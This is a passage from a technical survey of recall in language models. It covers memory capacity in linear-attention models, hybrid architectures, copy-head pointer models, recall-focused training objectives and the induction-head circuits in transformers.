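Lindqvist and Orvieto measured capacity by training small models on MQAR with more pairs than the models could hold. With a state of 1,024 numbers, a vocabulary of 8,192 and 64 pairs, the models retrieved about 32 pairs. Koren and colleagues' formula predicts 26 correct answers for 64 pairs, 31 for 48 and 29 for 32. The estimate is therefore about the right size, even though the formula was derived for a different layer and for much larger numbers of pairs.

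When the state had *S* = 256 or 4,096 entries, the capacity was again about *S*/32. Accuracy fell gradually as the number of pairs increased, as expected from interference. At a fixed state size, Lindqvist and Orvieto varied the width from 32 to 512, the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million and the number of heads from 1 to 16. Most of these models stayed close to *S*/32. The main exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some models with few heads and unequal key and value sizes.

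With a vocabulary of 32,768, the capacity was about *S*/36. They also tested copying, with random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, and got about *S*/30 tokens right. Since only half of their MQAR vocabulary serves as values, each value carries 12 bits with the smaller vocabulary and 14 with the larger. These figures can be converted into bits per stored number:

| Test | Possible answers | Correct answers | Bits per answer | Bits per stored number |
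|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQAR, vocabulary of 8,192 | 4,096 | *S*/32 | 12 | 0.38 |
| MQAR, vocabulary of 32,768 | 16,384 | *S*/36 | 14 | 0.39 |
| Copying random tokens | 4,096 | *S*/30 | 12 | 0.40 |

The last column is nearly constant, which supports the logarithmic dependence on vocabulary size. Its values are only about one-fortieth of the 16 bits that a 16-bit number could in principle hold, so interference limits these models well before they reach the bound set by the counting argument.

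### Capacity and learned use

Each layer of Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models has a state of *S* = 131,072 numbers, so the predicted capacity of *S*/36 is about 3,600 pairs. To test this prediction, they trained single layers of this size on MQAR, gradually increasing the number of pairs to 4,096 in a context of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of the pairs and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018.

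A context of 4,096 tokens has fewer than 4,096 adjacent pairs, and at the AR-hit rate of 1.7%, only about 70 of its tokens require recalling a rare pair. The model can't predict which pairs it will need, so it has to store many more than 70. Even so, one layer could in principle hold most of the pairs in the context, and the language models have 20 layers.

The pretrained DeltaNet fell far short of this. It had already done far worse than softmax attention at predicting the second copy of a 2,048-token passage. With 4,096-token passages, its accuracy fell almost to what it would be without seeing the passage. The longer test is not entirely fair, because the first copy alone fills the context length used in pretraining, and softmax attention reached only 33% accuracy under the same conditions.

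Lindqvist and Orvieto then fine-tuned the same DeltaNet on copying passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8%, with no change to the architecture or state size. After further training on longer passages, it reached 98% at 16,384 tokens and 77% at 32,768, twice the longest passage it had trained on. The model received the correct preceding tokens at every step, which makes the task easier, but this was also true before fine-tuning.

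The fine-tuning reduced accuracy on ordinary text with no earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%. Storing exact passages may leave less of the state for everything else a language model has to track. Alternatively, the model may have lost some of its ability to predict ordinary text because it was now training only on copying. Mixing recall training into normal pretraining would better test whether one model can both recall exact passages and predict ordinary text.

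State size can also overstate capacity when training leaves part of the state unused. This explains why GLA and KDA did much worse than DeltaNet at copying 4,096 random tokens with a single layer. In both models, each key channel fades at its own rate. In 31% of GLA's channels and 44% of KDA's, the contents lost half their strength in less than one token, so these channels could store almost nothing. When Lindqvist and Orvieto switched the fading off without retraining, GLA's accuracy fell from 67% to 58% and KDA's from 48% to 0.4%, evidently because the rest of each network had come to depend on the fading.

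### The recall gap at ordinary lengths

Fixed memory is often given as the reason linear models recall less than transformers. This must be true for long enough contexts. If all 20 layers of the DeltaNet could pool their memory perfectly, they would hold roughly 70,000 pairs, and no amount of training would let the model recall everything in a context with many times that number of unrelated facts.

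The fine-tuning result is strong evidence against a simple shortage of memory capacity at 4,096 tokens. The token-level comparisons found deficits on AR hits in models of the same size and design, at this context length. Those models had enough capacity for the information but did not learn to store and retrieve it reliably.

The architecture is still part of the cause, because models with softmax attention learned to copy from the same training text. Lindqvist and Orvieto mention two possible reasons from earlier work: linear attention tends to spread its weight over many tokens instead of picking out one, and many recurrent designs favour recent tokens. Few predictions in ordinary text depend on exact recall, so training on it also does little to counter these tendencies.

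State size may also matter when a model stores far less than the theoretical limit. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* compares six kinds of model trained on MQAR with many different state sizes. Within each kind, a larger state almost always meant better recall. Koren and colleagues found that pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters recalled less accurately as the number of facts grew, and that the model with the largest state held up best. Interference is one explanation, since every additional pair adds some noise even in a state that is far from full. A larger state may also make a workable storage scheme easier for training to find. The pretrained models also differ in parameter count, so their results can't separate these effects.

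## Experiments that give models better recall

If poor recall explains a model's higher loss, improving its recall should lower the loss. Researchers have tested this by adding attention to convolutional models, giving transformers a separate copying mechanism, and changing how linear-attention models train. Recall improved in all of these experiments, but average loss fell in some and rose in others.

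### Attention where tokens repeat

Arora and colleagues started from BaseConv, their own simplified gated convolution. They had some success on MQAR when they replaced its fixed filters with input-dependent ones that shift the sequence by the distance between matching keys. But such filters are hard to build without giving the model access to later tokens, so for real text they added a little attention instead.

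They used three attention layers, which made up 10% of the layers at about 160 million parameters and 6.3% at about 350 million. A selection rule controlled where the attention had any effect:

$$y_i = f_i \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} v_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ and $v_j$ are the usual attention weights and values, and $f_i$ is 1 where the rule allows attention and 0 elsewhere. The main rule allows attention if the current token appeared earlier in the text. At the second "Tim", for example, the model can look up what followed the first one. In another version, the model learned to pick 256 positions in each text. The researchers also tried random positions, as a control, and all positions.

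The table shows perplexities for the smaller size.

| Model | Overall | AR hits | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| BaseConv alone | 12.90 | 8.68 | 13.29 |
| BaseConv, attention at random positions | 12.13 | 5.33 | 12.83 |
| BaseConv, attention at repeated tokens | 11.06 | 2.70 | 12.19 |
| BaseConv, attention at learned positions | 11.06 | 3.20 | 12.14 |
| BaseConv, attention at all positions | 9.57 | 2.01 | 10.76 |

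Adding attention at repeated tokens removed 1.84 points of the 1.89-point perplexity gap between BaseConv and the transformer, which is the 97.4% reported in the paper's abstract. The same calculation gives 94% for the larger models.

The published perplexities imply that only about half of the reduction in loss came from AR hits, and the rest from other tokens. The resulting model was still worse than the transformer on AR hits but made up for it by being slightly better on other tokens.

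The benefit spread so widely because the selection rule applies wherever the current token has appeared before. Godey and Artzi found that this is true of about 60% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu. At all of those positions, the three layers can read any earlier token for any purpose. The experiment therefore shows that a few layers of attention, active at perhaps half the positions, can close the gap, but not that recall alone would close it.

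The random control is also hard to interpret. Attention at random positions closed 41% of the gap at the smaller size, but raised BaseConv's perplexity from 11.01 to 12.94 at the larger size. A model should be able to learn to ignore attention that doesn't help, so the larger run may have trained badly.

With attention at every position in the three layers, the larger hybrid had a perplexity of 8.59, compared with 9.44 for the transformer, and used 18% less computation. Their perplexities on AR hits were almost equal, at 1.95 and 1.98, so nearly all of the hybrid's advantage was on other tokens. Li and Merrill later found the same for a much larger hybrid.

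### The hybrids of 2025 and 2026

Developers of large models have since widely adopted hybrids, usually with a larger share of attention than Arora and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced KDA in *Kimi Linear* and combined it with full attention. According to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that three KDA layers per full-attention layer gave the best compromise between efficiency and performance. Several other developers chose the same ratio. The table draws on *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) and the developers' own papers, including *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

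| Model | Cheaper layer | Cheaper layers per full-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | KDA | about 3 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| AliceAI 80B | KDA | 3 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Sliding-window attention | 5 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | Linear attention | 7 |

Sliding-window attention covers only a fixed number of recent tokens, so its memory is limited too. Kimi-K3 also mixes KDA with full attention, as its memory-use figures in *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) show.

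Much of the appeal of hybrid models is that they use less memory. *Olmo Hybrid* calculates that, for a text of 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer with 32 heads stores 512 mebibytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one mebibyte. The hybrid also needed 35% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3, the comparable transformer, to reach the same loss on web text.

More exact lookup can't explain that result, because both models use full attention in a quarter of their layers. Olmo 3 uses sliding-window attention in the rest, and the researchers replaced only those layers. They argue that the advantage comes from what recurrent and attention layers can compute together, such as tracking the values of variables as a program runs.

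RULER is a set of tests that mostly involve finding information in long texts. When both models used the same method to extend their context, the transformer scored higher at 4,000 tokens (95.8 vs. 92.8) and the hybrid scored higher at 64,000 (76.9 vs. 70.9).

The choice of fixed-state layer also matters. In experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, AliceAI's developers replaced Gated DeltaNet with KDA. Loss fell by about 0.02, and scores on educational tasks and information extraction rose by 2 to 4 percentage points. Loss and recall improved together, but mathematics scores rose by a similar amount or more, so KDA probably helps with more than recall.

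### Copy-Paste Language Models

A transformer that has found "Okonkwo" earlier in the text still has to produce the name through its output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. A *pointer* avoids this step by selecting a position in the text and repeating the token there. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) added a pointer to an LSTM, which could then either repeat a recent word or choose one from its vocabulary as usual. The aim was to improve predictions of rare words, which language models often missed even when the context made them obvious. The model set a record perplexity of 70.9 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, with far fewer parameters than a standard LSTM.

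Pointers went out of fashion when transformers arrived, because attention can already retrieve any earlier token. Godey and Artzi brought them back in October 2026 with Copy-Paste Language Models. These have a copy head next to the ordinary output layer. At position *t*, the head gives each position $\tau$ up to and including *t* a weight $\alpha_t(\tau)$, which it calculates from queries and keys as softmax attention does. The probability of copying a particular token *v* is the total weight on the positions where it appears:

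$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t \,:\, x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

If "Okonkwo" has appeared three times, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, its copy probability is 0.8. A token that hasn't appeared has a copy probability of zero.

The model also needs to decide when to copy. Its ordinary output layer has one extra entry that stands for "copy", and the probability $c_t$ of this entry acts as a gate. The copy head can still decline by putting some of its weight, $s_t$, on a dummy position called a sink. The final prediction is a mixture of the ordinary distribution $p_{\text{LM}}$ and the copy distribution:

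$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda_t)\, p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t\, p_{\text{copy}}(v), \qquad \lambda_t = c_t (1 - s_t)$$

Suppose the ordinary output gives "Okonkwo" a probability of 0.01, the copy head gives it 0.8, and $\lambda_t$ is 0.3. The mixture gives it 0.247, and the loss falls from 4.61 to 1.40 nats. If the next word isn't in the context, the mixture gives it a probability 30% lower than the ordinary output does, which raises the loss by 0.36 nats. Training uses only the ordinary next-token loss, so the model has to learn when the expected benefit of copying outweighs this possible increase in loss.

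The formula is similar to the one Merity and colleagues used. In their model, the pointer's sentinel was the only gate, so the model had to calculate the pointer weights before determining whether to copy.

#### Results

Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, each with and without the copy head. Some used full attention, some used sliding windows of 256 tokens at the larger size, and some mixed the two. At 1.7 billion parameters, the copy head added 0.5% to the parameters and about 3% to the computation.

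It lowered perplexity in every case. On FinePDFs, a collection of text from PDF documents, the improvement at the largest size was 0.5 to 1.5 points. The improvement was smaller on text like the training data, between 0.11 and 0.41 points in one comparison. Models with full or mixed attention reached their counterparts' final loss 1.25 times as fast, and the sliding-window model did so twice as fast.

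The researchers then fine-tuned the largest models on instructions and answers. The table gives the percentage of problems these models solved without and with the copy head. A problem counts as solved if at least one of several attempts was correct. MATH and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, and the MATH scores cover only the two easiest levels. HumanEval and MBPP contain programming tasks.

| Attention | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
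|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 13.9 → 17.5 | 28.9 → 33.1 | 20.4 → 21.1 | 16.9 → 17.5 |
| Mixed | 16.5 → 17.4 | 27.9 → 30.4 | 19.8 → 22.1 | 19.0 → 17.4 |
| Sliding-window | 7.2 → 16.4 | 18.6 → 25.2 | 15.4 → 19.2 | 16.1 → 20.8 |

The sliding-window models gained most, as one would expect, since the copy head was their only direct access to distant text. The full-attention models could already look up any token, so their gains need another explanation.

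#### Gains on tokens that the model does not copy

Godey and Artzi sorted tokens by the probability of the copy entry and found that the copy head lowered loss in every group, including tokens where that probability was close to zero. The model was barely copying on those tokens, so its ordinary predictions had also improved.

They attribute this mainly to a better training signal. A network learns from gradients, which indicate how each of its numbers should change to reduce the loss. In the 135-million-parameter model, the output layer turns 576 numbers into scores for 49,152 tokens. During training, the corrections to all those scores pass back through the same 576 numbers, and more than 99% of the gradient's size is lost. The copy head scores positions instead of vocabulary entries, at most 2,048 of them in this model, and early in a text it preserves up to 85% of the gradient's size.

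To test this explanation, they trained a model in which gradients from the copy head could not reach the rest of the network. The head could still copy and learn how to form its queries and keys. This version improved loss by 0.008 nats, about a quarter of the full version's 0.031.

However, cutting off the gradient also stopped the network from learning representations that make copying accurate. The average $\lambda_t$ fell from 0.091 to 0.036, so worse copying may explain part of the lost benefit.

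In a second test, the models read text one byte at a time. This leaves only 257 possible outputs, fewer than the model's 576 numbers, so the output layer is no longer a bottleneck. The copy head was as active as before but gave no benefit. This supports the gradient explanation, although the byte-level models also saw only about a quarter as much text in each context, so they had fewer distant words to copy. Both tests used one training run per model, at the smallest size.

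The copy head may also free other parts of the network for other functions, since the models with one developed fewer induction heads than usual. These possibilities make lower perplexity a poor measure of how much copying contributes, because a mechanism designed for copying can reduce loss mostly by helping the network learn other things.

Adding a copying mechanism after training did very little. Godey and Artzi added a cache to their trained 1.7-billion-parameter models without copy heads, much like the cache that had helped Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM. The best cache weight was at most 0.002. With full attention, perplexity stayed at 9.17, compared with 9.06 for the model trained with a copy head.

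Copying did matter on some tasks. The largest gains on LongBench, a set of long-context tasks, came from TREC, where the model classifies questions after seeing labelled examples. Scores rose by 16 to 29 percentage points, probably because the correct label usually appears in the examples. But this is a kind of few-shot learning that copying can solve. Also, after fine-tuning, the full-attention model with a copy head scored lower on TREC than the one without.

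### Training linear attention to recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto found that DeltaNet could learn to copy thousands of tokens but did not learn it from ordinary text. So they made recall more useful to their 340-million-parameter models during the last 20% of training, without changing the architecture, the size of the memory, or the number of tokens and training steps.

One change, *sentence repetition*, copied passages averaging 64 tokens from one sentence boundary to a later one in the same context, with a target of 10% copied tokens. This raised the share of AR hits in the training text from 1.7% to 2.86%.

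The other was to give more weight to predictions that benefit from distant text. The method adapts LongCE, a weighted loss that Fang and colleagues proposed along with their long-short difference. For each token, $\Delta_t$ is that difference in nats, with a short context of at most 512 tokens. The training loss is a weighted average of the losses with the full context,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_t w_t \ln p_{\text{full}}(x_t)}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} \min(e^{\Delta_t}, 5) & \text{if } \Delta_t > 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

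and tokens with fewer than 128 tokens of short context always have a weight of 1. If the full context raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, $\Delta_t$ is 1.10 and the token counts three times. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 is below the threshold, so that token counts once. A rise from 0.05 to 0.6 would count twelve times without the limit of five.

Lindqvist and Orvieto call this *thresholded LongCE*. The original version has no threshold, so it also adjusts the weights of the many tokens that distant text helps or harms only slightly. A limitation of both versions is that a token that depends on a distant cue gets no extra weight until the model has begun to use that cue.

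The table shows the results for KDA. The extraction score is the average accuracy on SWDE and FDA, and the question-answering score is the average accuracy on the other four recall benchmarks, all with their usual prompts. Mean perplexity covers WikiText and LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage. Rows below the first give changes.

| Training | Held-out loss, nats | Extraction, % | Question answering, % | Mean perplexity |
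|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.344 | 21.0 | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| AR hits count five times | +0.016 | +2.6 | +1.6 | −0.1 |
| Sentence repetition | +0.012 | +10.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| LongCE | +0.087 | +8.3 | +4.4 | +3.7 |
| Thresholded LongCE | +0.033 | +8.5 | +5.0 | +1.3 |
| Repetition and thresholded LongCE | +0.054 | +18.1 | +4.9 | +1.9 |

The combination raised extraction by an average of 18.5 percentage points and question answering by 5.2 across the four linear designs. It also made mean perplexity worse by 2.0 points.

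Giving AR hits more weight was the most direct approach, but it had the smallest effect on extraction, even though it greatly reduced the loss on AR hits. One reason may be that most AR hits repeat something from the last 511 tokens, a range over which linear models already recall fairly well. Low loss on rare repeated pairs evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can find a fact in a long document.

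#### The long-distance gap

The combined training had a large effect on AR hits whose pair last appeared at least 512 tokens earlier. The table shows each linear model's loss minus a softmax model's loss, in nats.

| Linear model's training | Softmax model's training | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Combined | Standard | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
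| Combined | Combined | +0.32 | +0.34 | +0.28 | +0.22 |

With better training, all four linear models overtook a transformer trained the standard way. But the same training improved the transformer by 0.37 nats, so it stayed ahead when both received it. Better training therefore closed roughly a third of the gap between equally trained models, and the architecture accounts for the rest. At shorter distances, the gap between the linear models and the standard transformer barely changed.

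Better prediction of individual tokens also didn't guarantee fully correct answers. In one RULER test, the model must find a number hidden in ordinary text. A KDA model that had both changes throughout training answered 99% of these questions correctly at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. When it received the correct preceding tokens at each step, it predicted at least 95% of the answer tokens correctly at all three lengths. One early mistake can ruin a long answer, and small differences in the prompt or the length seem to determine whether the model makes one.

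#### Better recall with worse perplexity

All of the training changes improved KDA's recall, but none lowered its held-out loss. Better recall has little effect on the average loss because distant AR hits make up only 0.29% of the held-out tokens. The combined training lowered KDA's loss on these hits by 0.48 nats, which takes about 0.0014 nats off the average, or about 0.0015 with the small improvement on nearer AR hits. The average loss still rose by 0.054 nats, because other tokens added more than 30 times as much to it as AR hits took off.

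This doesn't mean that recall itself interferes with language modelling, because repeated sentences take the place of new text and the weighted loss optimizes something other than the average loss that determines perplexity. The transformer showed a similar trade-off. The combined training raised its extraction score from 52.1% to 65.4% but worsened its mean perplexity by about 2.1 points.

Recall can also improve further without a larger increase in loss. When Lindqvist and Orvieto used both changes from the start of KDA's training, extraction reached 48.9%, compared with 39.1% when they used them only at the end. Mean perplexity rose by about the same amount, 1.8 points instead of 1.9. In a smaller KDA model with about 62 million parameters, repeating sentences throughout training improved recall from exact cues by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 8.0 when the repetition came only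 at the end. Held-out loss rose by 0.029 nats in both cases.

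## How attention heads copy: the induction circuit

Godey and Artzi added a special copy head to their models, but ordinary transformers learn to copy with their standard attention heads. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how this happens in small transformers with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They found that two heads in different layers work together, a combination known as the induction circuit.

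### One sequence, step by step

When a transformer reads "Tim Rice wrote the words and Tim", it keeps a list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each position. The list starts as a representation of the token there, and each attention head reads from it and adds its own output. Different heads can use different directions within the stream, so a later head can still read what an earlier one added.

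In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it, whatever the tokens are, and adds the previous token's identity to the residual stream.

| Position | Token | Previous token, as recorded in the stream | Record matches the final "Tim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tim | start of text | no |
| 2 | Rice | Tim | yes |
| 3 | wrote | Rice | no |
| 4 | the | wrote | no |
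| 5 | words | the | no |
| 6 | and | words | no |
| 7 | Tim | and | no |

In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 7 from the current token, "Tim". It computes its keys from the records of previous tokens, so the only matching key is the one at "Rice". The head attends to that position and takes its value from "Rice" itself, which raises the model's score for "Rice" as the next token. The model's last step turns these scores, called *logits*, into probabilities.

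The match has to be strong because softmax attention gives every position some weight. If the match scores 6 and the other seven positions (including a marker at the start of the text) each score 0, "Rice" gets 98% of the attention. With 999 other positions, it would get only 29%, and the match would have to score about 10 to raise this to 96%. When the current token has not appeared before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the start marker and add almost nothing.

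Two separate sets of weights control where a head attends and what it adds. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position *i*, then, apart from a scaling factor,

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where softmax turns the scores into the attention weights $A_{ij}$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the weights for queries and keys, and $W_{OV}$ combines those for values and outputs. In the induction circuit, the first head affects the keys of the second, which Elhage and colleagues call *K-composition*.

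There is at least one other way to build an induction head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a circuit that uses positions. An earlier head finds the previous "Tim" and copies its position number to the current token. The induction head then shifts that number forward by one in its query and attends to the resulting position. This circuit works only in models that add position information to the residual stream.

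### What a single layer does instead

A single attention layer has no record of previous tokens to match, and Sanford and colleagues' proof relies on this limitation. One-layer models still copy in a cruder way. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head in such a model acts on *skip-trigrams*, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which the head attends from B back to A and changes the probability of C. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. They attended to tokens that could plausibly come next, based on which tokens tend to follow each other in the training data.

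This can come close to induction. The model's tokenizer represents " Ralph", with its leading space, as one token, but splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". But they depend on having learned this particular combination, so they can't do the same for two arbitrary tokens.

Skip-trigrams also cause characteristic mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because where it attends and how it affects the output are determined separately. An induction head avoids this by using what followed the current token earlier in the text.

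### The circuit in the weights

Elhage and colleagues tested their explanation by examining the model's weights. If a head copies, multiplying its output weights through to the logits should give a matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that attending to a group of tokens raises that group's logits. The weights that match the current token with a record of the previous token should also give positive eigenvalues. In their two-layer model, all the induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures. The researchers caution that a matrix can have positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens, so positive eigenvalues only indicate copying on average.

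*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports an even simpler structure in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained to read pairs of items and labels and then give the label for a repeated item. When the trained weights are expressed in terms of tokens and positions, nearly all the large values in each layer lie along a single diagonal. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second matches the token that the first retrieved, and the output layer produces the token that the second retrieved.

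They then analysed training in a simplified version of this model with $28D^2$ weights, where *D* is the length of the list that represents an item. They proved that the weights can vary in only 19 independent ways during training, if they start at zero, each step uses the average over all possible data, and the data have no preferred direction. With *D* = 64, for example, 19 numbers would describe all 114,688 weights. In experiments, only three of the 19 became large:

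- one makes each label attend to the item before it
- one makes the repeated item attend to the label with a matching record
- one outputs that label.

When the researchers trained only these three numbers, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner. They also proved that the three always grow in the same order and that the total time needed to learn the task increases with the square of the context length. Their task uses random items and scores only the final answer, so the result doesn't predict when these heads will form in a language model.

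### Two tests with random tokens

Feed-forward layers make weights much harder to interpret, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by two things a head must do on random tokens. A model can't predict these tokens from its knowledge of which words go together.

The first is *prefix matching*, which means attending to the token that would come next if the earlier pattern repeated. For a random sequence of *N* tokens that appears twice in a row, the prefix-matching score is

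$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=N+1}^{2N} A_{t,\,t-N+1}$$

where $A_{t,s}$ is the attention from position *t* to position *s*. In `q f x q f x`, the second "q" is at position 4, so its target is position 2, the first "f". A score of 1 means that the head always puts all its attention on the target. When *N* is 25, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.03.

Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times, put a start marker in front, and averaged each head's score over ten such sequences. Without the marker, some heads score far too low. In their models with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads were in the first half of the network.

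The second requirement is *copying*, which means raising the logit of the attended token. The researchers converted each head's output directly into logits, leaving out any processing by later layers. They then calculated

$$\frac{r_a}{\sum_k r_k}, \qquad r_k = \max(0,\, \ell_k - \bar{\ell})$$

where $\ell_k$ is the head's effect on the logit of token *k*, $\bar{\ell}$ is its average effect and *a* is the attended token. The sum covers the tokens in the test sequence. They rescaled the result so that 1 means the head raises only the attended token and −1 means it raises only others.

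#### What a high score leaves open

A high prefix-matching score doesn't show that a head copies, because the score depends only on attention. A head could attend to "Rice" and lower its logit. *Copy-suppression heads* behave similarly, making the model less likely to repeat an earlier token they attend to. This helps with a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where repeating "John" would be wrong. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier circuit analysis that found heads that remove names in this type of task. In Olsson and colleagues' models, heads with high prefix-matching scores usually had positive copying scores too, but researchers who report only prefix-matching scores can't tell copying heads from copy-suppression heads.

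The copying score can also miss heads that contribute indirectly. Olsson and colleagues describe a head that attends from a word in one language to the matching place in an earlier translation. This head doesn't always raise the correct logit directly, and they suspect that later layers process its output.

Passing both tests doesn't show how a head behaves on ordinary text. Each token in the repeated random sequence normally has only one possible successor, but in a real document "Tim" might be followed by "Rice" in one place and "Burton" in another. The test can't show whether a head would choose correctly between them.

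### Matching more than one token

One way to choose is to match a longer stretch of text. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, trained transformers on strings from randomly generated artificial languages, with a new language in each sequence. In an eight-layer model with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, and together they gave each position a record of the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the last two tokens. If the text ended in "nh", the head attended to whatever had followed "nh" earlier. The researchers call this an *n-gram head*.

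The attention pattern alone doesn't show that such heads help with real text, so Akyürek and colleagues built fixed n-gram heads, which attend equally to all matching places, into 340-million-parameter language models. Adding heads that match one, two and three tokens lowered a transformer's perplexity from 16.96 to 15.82, even though a transformer can learn such heads by itself. Most of GLA's gain came from matching longer sequences, since heads that match only one token lowered its perplexity from 15.65 to 15.54, while the full set lowered it to 15.24.

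Exact matches become rare as the sequence gets longer, so a model also has to use partial ones. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer induction circuit can do this. Several first-layer heads record the last *k* tokens at each position. The second-layer head then gives each candidate position *s* a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r \in M_s} \beta_r\Big)$$

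where $M_s$ is the set of places at which the tokens before *s* match the most recent tokens, and $\beta_r$ is the importance of place *r*.

Suppose that *k* is 2 and each $\beta_r$ is 3. An exact match then has weight of about 403, a match on one token has weight 20, and no match has weight 1. If the text contains one exact match followed by "Rice", ten partial matches followed by "Burton" and 100 other positions followed by neither, the head gives "Rice" 57% of its attention and "Burton" 29%. If each $\beta_r$ is 6, "Rice" gets about 98%. A start marker can add a fixed weight divided equally among all tokens, which makes the prediction more cautious when there are few matches. D'Angelo and colleagues report that transformers trained on random sequences with these statistical dependencies learned the predicted attention patterns.

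### Heads that adapt to the wider context

In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that select between a token's possible successors in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They built sequences from chunks such as `a b c`, `b c a` and `c b a`, in random order. The token `c` comes before `a` in `b c a` and before `b` in `c b a`, so its correct successor depends on the chunk.

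The researchers first selected induction heads with a test on repeated random tokens, then checked where these heads attended in the new sequences. Heads in earlier layers attended to any successor, while some in later layers learned, over the course of the sequence, to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk. They also tried a text that mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and finally the Alamo again, followed by "San". An adaptive head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early head attended about equally to both.

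The adaptive heads seem to get their information about the wider context from previous-token heads. When Saanum and colleagues switched off a previous-token head in the layer just before an adaptive head, the adaptive head still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right ones. So the disabled head must have carried information about the chunk, while other heads supplied enough information for the basic match. The information about the chunk could have built up gradually across layers, since each layer can pass along what earlier layers collected.

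Related heads, called *retrieval heads*, attend to a passage far back in a long text while the model copies from it. The name describes what these heads do, not how they find the passage. Oskin's results for Mistral-7B suggest that matching recent tokens only partly explains how they find it.

### Similar meanings and related words

Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis about large models also covers *fuzzy induction*, where the earlier tokens only need to resemble the current ones. Their clearest example is a head in layer 26 of a 40-layer model. They gave the model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number labels one of four categories, each pairing a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the labels of earlier lines from the same category, compared with about 25% if it had chosen among earlier labels at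 random. The head also passed the random-token test. This is good evidence that one head can do both exact and fuzzy induction, but it doesn't show how many heads do.

Ren and colleagues extend the term further, to *semantic induction heads*. If a text says that someone uses a pen for writing, such a head may attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "writing". They measured this with a *relation index*, the share of a head's positive effect on earlier tokens that goes to the related word. They calculated it only when the head attended strongly to the first word of the pair.

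In InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, the highest relation index values for subject-verb and verb-object links were close to 0.3. When the researchers replaced the related word with an arbitrary one, all heads scored below 0.1. They also tested seven relations of meaning, such as "part of" and "used for", and found between 5 and 15 heads for each. A head can score highly without any prefix matching because the index doesn't require the current token to have appeared before.

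### How far the term can stretch

These extensions make it more plausible that induction heads do more than repeat text, but they also make the claim harder to test. Fuzzy induction requires only that the earlier tokens be similar to the current ones "in some space". If researchers can choose the kind of similarity after seeing what a head does, almost any head that attends to an earlier token and promotes something related will count as an induction head. The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning would then amount to the claim that attention explains it.

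D'Angelo and colleagues avoid this by specifying the similarity measure in advance. In their circuit, each additional matching token multiplies the attention weight by a fixed factor, and measurements could test this prediction. But their measure counts only identical tokens, so it can't explain how "June grape" matches "January kiwi".

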